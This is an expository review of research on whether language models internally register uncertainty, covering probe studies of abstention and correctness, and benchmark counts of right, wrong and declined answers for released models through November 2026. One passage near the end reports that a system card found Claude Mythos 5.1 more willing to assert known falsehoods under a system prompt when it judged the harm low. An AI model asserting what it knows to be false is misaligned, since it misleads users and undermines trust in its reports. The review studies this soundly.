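Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied five reasoning models on the unanswerable mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into three classes:

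- *correct abstention*, in which the model says that it doesn't know;
- *hallucinated answer*, in which it invents what is missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge;
- *cognitive fixation*, in which it keeps reasoning until it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the problems, gave a hallucinated answer to 28% and ran out of tokens on 55%. Most of its failures were therefore unfinished responses rather than confident guesses. In one failure, it repeatedly returned to an operation that the problem never defined, and at one point wrote that there might not be enough information.

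Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model said "I don't know" at some point. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. But the request itself told the models that the problem was unanswerable, so the correct explanations are weak evidence that they had already recognised this.

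Their linear probes are better evidence. They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and averaged the predictions over all the tokens a model had written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Late in the reasoning, however, a model has often written that information is missing, so a probe may only detect the effect of that text on the hidden states. One model had edited all the unanswerable problems, so the probes could also have learned traces of its editing.

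### A probe that triggers abstention

Liu and colleagues then used the probe while the model was reasoning. When the predicted probability that a problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, software inserted a warning that the question might lack information, with an instruction to stop and answer "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on anything undefined. The software could also end the reasoning early.

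| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems, before | After | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Part of the gain came from the instruction. When the probe only ended the reasoning early, abstention in R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose to just 26.1%, and hallucinated answers became more common. The probe also contributed. Liu and colleagues tested three models with the intervention triggered by an intermediate answer of "I don't know" instead of by the probe, and abstention was 8 to 32 percentage points lower.

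The stable accuracy doesn't rule out unnecessary abstentions, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B originally failed 38% of the answerable problems, and abstaining on those wouldn't lower its accuracy. Tsvilodub and colleagues found many such abstentions with a similar method.

The intervention shows that a tuned model's activations contain a usable signal. Liu and colleagues didn't test the models as they were before reasoning training, so that training might have weakened the signal or created it.

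### Probes of correct answers

Other probes predict whether a model's answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning of five distilled models and QwQ-32B into segments that each reached an intermediate answer. They trained small classifiers, many of them linear, on the last hidden state of each segment. Most had an AUROC above 0.7 on problems similar to their training data, and one exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

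The low ECE describes the probe, which learned from labelled answers how often each activation pattern accompanies a correct answer. Like a fitted temperature, the probe needs new labels when the questions change. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH had an ECE of 0.03 on similar problems and 0.28 on AIME, although its AUROC on AIME was still 0.76.

Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident in an intermediate answer cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The models therefore often kept reasoning after their hidden states indicated a right answer, so they don't seem to make full use of that information.

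Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens this signal, because their method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on the distilled Llama. However, the two models wrote very different solutions, and a single hidden state may summarize the Instruct model's solutions poorly. The signal evidently isn't specific to reasoning models. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged the Instruct model's hidden states over each whole solution to MATH problems, and a linear classifier then identified correct solutions with about 80% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' best reported accuracy for the distilled Llama, on intermediate answers, is 79%.

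The model's uncertainty may also be visible in its written reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A separate language model that read only the visible text reached 0.770. The test included just 45 wrong answers, so the difference is not meaningful, but the result shows why a probe needs to be compared with a good predictor that uses only the text.

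### The same probe before and after tuning

To find out whether tuning destroys information, researchers have to compare a model with its earlier versions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how these versions represent the truth of simple statements, such as those about which country a city is in. They subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as the probe's weights, w.

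On statements about cities, this probe was 81% accurate in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 95% in the Instruct version. When applied to the Instruct model, the base model's probe was within four percentage points of the accuracy of the Instruct model's own probe on all six topics. Adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model's hidden states changed its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own direction. Tuning therefore preserved the information about whether statements are true, and the tuned model's answers still depended on it.

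This is good evidence against a general loss, but it concerns statements that the model reads. A model could classify such statements correctly and still be unable to tell which of its own answers are guesses. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides evidence about the model's own knowledge. It found features in the base version of Gemma 2 that respond to known and unknown people and things. In the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, strengthening an "unknown" feature produced refusals almost every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Tuning had apparently linked a signal already present in the base model to refusal.

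Du and colleagues also examined whether *entropy neurons* explain tuned models' higher confidence. These neurons sharpen or flatten the output probabilities without changing their order, much like a temperature setting. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't explain the change. However, the neurons might still activate more or less strongly after tuning, which a comparison of weights can't detect.

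*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that training destroys the model's internal information about its uncertainty, but the paper's table of results probably contains the wrong numbers and can't support the claim. The table reports the accuracy of probes trained to predict whether a model would answer TriviaQA questions correctly. After reinforcement learning, this accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% in one model and from 53.9% to 15.5% in another. A probe with two possible outputs can't sensibly be 15.5% accurate, since reversing its predictions would make it 84.5% accurate. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are also identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA.

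Their measurements of sampling agreement are more useful. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.156 after reinforcement learning without an SFT stage, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which was trained by imitation. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model trained with both methods. However, these figures are based on the models' outputs, so they don't show what uncertainty remains inside the models.

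A before-and-after test also needs a new probe for each version of the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes to identify which task a prompt had assigned to which name. The accuracy of a probe trained only on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. The model could have lost the rest of the information, or could hold it in a form that a linear probe reads less well. A direct test for lost uncertainty would train a new probe after each training stage to predict whether the model's own answers to the same set of questions are correct.

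### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Some errors may leave little trace even in the hidden states. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he lived for years, instead of "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors *associated hallucinations* because the model relies on a real association with the person.

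They counted an error as associated if blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. The table shows how well four signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
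| Probe of the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes detected most errors well but were much weaker on associated errors. This is partly due to the definition of associated errors, which selects those that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Still, the result shows that a model can produce a false answer in much the same way as a true one. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in this model, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about.

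Cheang and colleagues found that agreement between sampled answers also distinguished poorly between associated errors and correct answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes wrong answers that have high probability and vary little in meaning across samples, even on questions where the model has the correct knowledge.

Tuning may make models repeat the same wrong answer more often. In an example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Llama3-8B changed its answer when the prompt was reworded, while the Instruct version gave the same wrong answer every time. This is only one example, but it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that variation between samples did little to identify errors in tuned models. However, Cheang and colleagues appear to have tested base models. If so, tuning can't be the only source of errors that resemble recall.

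### Missing conditions and missing facts

The type of question may explain why Liu and colleagues found a clear signal and Cheang and colleagues often didn't. A model can check the text of a mathematics problem for a length that the calculation needs, but it has no text to check a recalled birthplace against.

But missing facts aren't always hard to detect, since the same probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 on errors without a strong association. The difficulty seems to arise when the model has a plausible substitute for the missing fact. If it has learned nothing about an obscure person, its hidden states look different from those of successful recall. For a famous person, it has learned many associations, and a wrong one can produce nearly the same hidden states as a right one. The studies also used different models, prompts and measures, so a fair comparison would test both kinds of question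 on one model.

Because of this difference, refusal training works less well on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions it had answered wrongly without a strong association. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised refusals of such questions to only 33%. Rewarding abstention would run into the same problem, because the model has little internal information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources.

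## The record of released systems

Outsiders can't train probes on most commercial models because the developers don't release the weights. But they can ask these models factual questions and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The counts differ widely, even between models that answer about the same number of questions correctly.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer short factual questions more often than its chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models might be using their reasoning to identify questions they couldn't answer.

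A later reasoning model, o3, abstained much less than o1. OpenAI (2025) reported the results in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests). The tests included SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
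| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | +31 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | +26 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | +3 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | −2 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | −59 |

The last two columns are calculated from the card's accuracy and hallucination rates, assuming both are shares of all questions. The card describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the two rates would then add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to only 63%.

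On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1 did. Its share of right answers was 12 points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If the two models knew the same facts, o3 was right on only about 41% of the additional questions. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that more research is needed to understand the cause. The change on SimpleQA was small, partly because o1 already answered 91% of the questions.

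OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train both o1 and o3 to reason. The use of reinforcement learning therefore can't by itself explain why o3 abstains less than o1, although a larger amount of it, or different training questions, could.

### Similar accuracy with a third of the errors

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than the larger models, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But a model that doesn't know an answer can say so. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini on SimpleQA with a newer small model:

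| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of attempted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two points lower. If o4-mini had declined a random 52% of the questions, its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%, so the newer model must have chosen fairly well which questions to decline.

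OpenAI's later test, described in the section on grading, is a more direct check. When GPT-5-mini, apparently the same model, had to guess instead of declining, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered when it could decline.

The figures vary between tests. OpenAI's April system card gave o4-mini an accuracy of 20% instead of 24%, so a difference of two points between models means little. This variation is far too small to explain the difference in error rates, which was 49 points in September and 56 in the later test.

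### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

The most up-to-date comparison of different developers' models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent derived the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity.

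A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. The total, converted to a scale from −100 to 100, is

score = % right − % wrong.

In the earlier notation, this is a penalty of λ = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declines every question scores zero.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get right:

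hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model did not answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of those, or 23.8% of the whole test. About 26% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong.

The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning. A model can get a rate this low by declining to answer nearly every question, the same way it can get perfect abstention recall.

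### The leading models in November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark to remove questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis also compared 86 models' scores on the published questions with their scores on the questions it keeps private. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so memorising the published questions doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

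At the start of November, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, while Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11%. These figures determine the approximate shares of right and wrong answers, and hence what the scores would be under other penalties:

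| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly or not answered | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but made more than four times as many errors. About 7% of Carbon's full answers were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. Fable is the better model only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer. If the penalty is three times the credit, Fable scores hardly better than a model that never answers.

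Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%. But it wasn't among the three highest scorers, so its accuracy was at most about 48%, and it left at least half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Such a model's answers are safer to rely on, but someone who needs many answers may still prefer Carbon.

On a test from which the easiest questions had been removed, Carbon answered nearly three fifths correctly and about one in twenty incorrectly, and declined the rest. This suggests that a highly capable model doesn't have to lose the ability to decline. The test records only whether the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines, so it doesn't show how well calibrated Carbon's probabilities or stated confidence are.

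### Successive models from the same developer

Scores on the original version of AA-Omniscience rose quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus in first place (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis later reported scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

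A higher score can come from more right answers, fewer wrong ones or both, and developers improved in different ways. Google reduced errors with almost no change in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time but a hallucination rate of 88%. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was about 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score implies about 55%, so errors fell from about 39% of all questions to 22%.

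OpenAI made a similar change a little later. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, but its score of 20 means that it got 37% wrong, far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro at nearly the same accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If both models were right on 60% of the questions, wrong answers would fall from 37% to 20%, and the score would rise from 23 to 40.

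Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. The hallucination rate also rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Part of that increase comes from the definition of the rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, which made the divisor smaller, so the rate would have risen to about 67% even if the number of wrong answers had stayed the same.

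Fable's right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions, so the score didn't change. If the two versions had the same factual knowledge, the newer one was right on about half of the additional questions it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining are equally good under this scoring. A user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good would have been better off with the older model.

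Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern in the company's own tests. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. A test of abstention can't detect this kind of dishonesty, because the model isn't uncertain.

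These changes make it hard to identify a single trend in how new models handle uncertainty. The best scores have risen, and Google and OpenAI have shown that a new model can give far fewer wrong answers without giving fewer correct ones. But a newer model from the same developer may abstain less, so a user who relied on the old model's abstentions has to test the new one.

### Size, search and other differences between models

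A lower hallucination rate may reflect better training after pretraining, particularly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy on its test correlates closely with model size, so a model that knows about as much as its predecessor but declines to answer far more often has probably changed in its later training, not in its size or pretraining. The change could be in the example responses, the preference data, the reward for reasoning or the developer's instructions to the model, and the scores don't distinguish between these. Few developers release a base model and a checkpoint from each training stage, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, so outsiders can't repeat the test stage by stage for most models.

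A tested system may include more than one model. Artificial Analysis listed one entry as Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that another model answered some of the questions. If so, the entry's scores reflect the training of both models.

Access to search makes an even larger difference. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany. It begins with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each. The test counts an error if a cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the model's claim.

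| Model | Hallucination rate without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |

Search lowered Claude's rate by about 30 points, nearly as much as the difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 Thinking without search. Comparing an older model without search to a newer one with it would therefore reveal little about the effect of training. Search reduced invented references proportionally more than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of Claude's references that were wrong fell from 38.6% to 7%, while the share of claims not supported by their source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so a link to a real document is not a reliable sign that the model's claim is true.

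Reasoning reduced hallucinations in HalluHard, but more reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. OpenAI had observed something similar in o3. A model can therefore do worse on a test that counts errors in long answers because it writes more, even if each of its claims is as reliable as before.

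### Few published calibration figures

Users need calibration figures to judge a model's confidence in the answers it does give, but developers rarely publish these figures for their own models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families:

- GPT-5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss from OpenAI;
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic;
- Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 3 from Google;
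- DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

All nine reports give results on dozens of tests, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in any of them. The GPT-4 report had plotted the model's calibration before and after tuning, a comparison that later releases didn't include. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present their review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review also covers only one release per family and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

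The missing figures would take little extra work to produce for many tests, since exams in mathematics, science or programming already mark each answer right or wrong. A developer would only have to record the model's token probabilities or ask it how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that leaderboards add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in a paper's method. They consider this compatible with penalising wrong answers, as AA-Omniscience does. A penalty changes which model ranks first, and the calibration column would show users whether they can trust that model's confidence.

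Long answers are harder to score, because there may be many acceptable responses and no single probability that the whole text is right. An answer with 18 true claims out of 20, for example, is only partly right. Agents that carry out tasks over many steps are similarly hard to score. If one part of the system passes on a mistake with high confidence, later parts may act on it, and a measure of only the final result won't show where the error arose.

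For some of the nine families, outsiders can fill the gap themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which they could do because the developers released both. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, outside testers can ask for a stated confidence or draw repeated samples, but only the developers can compare the results with the base model's.
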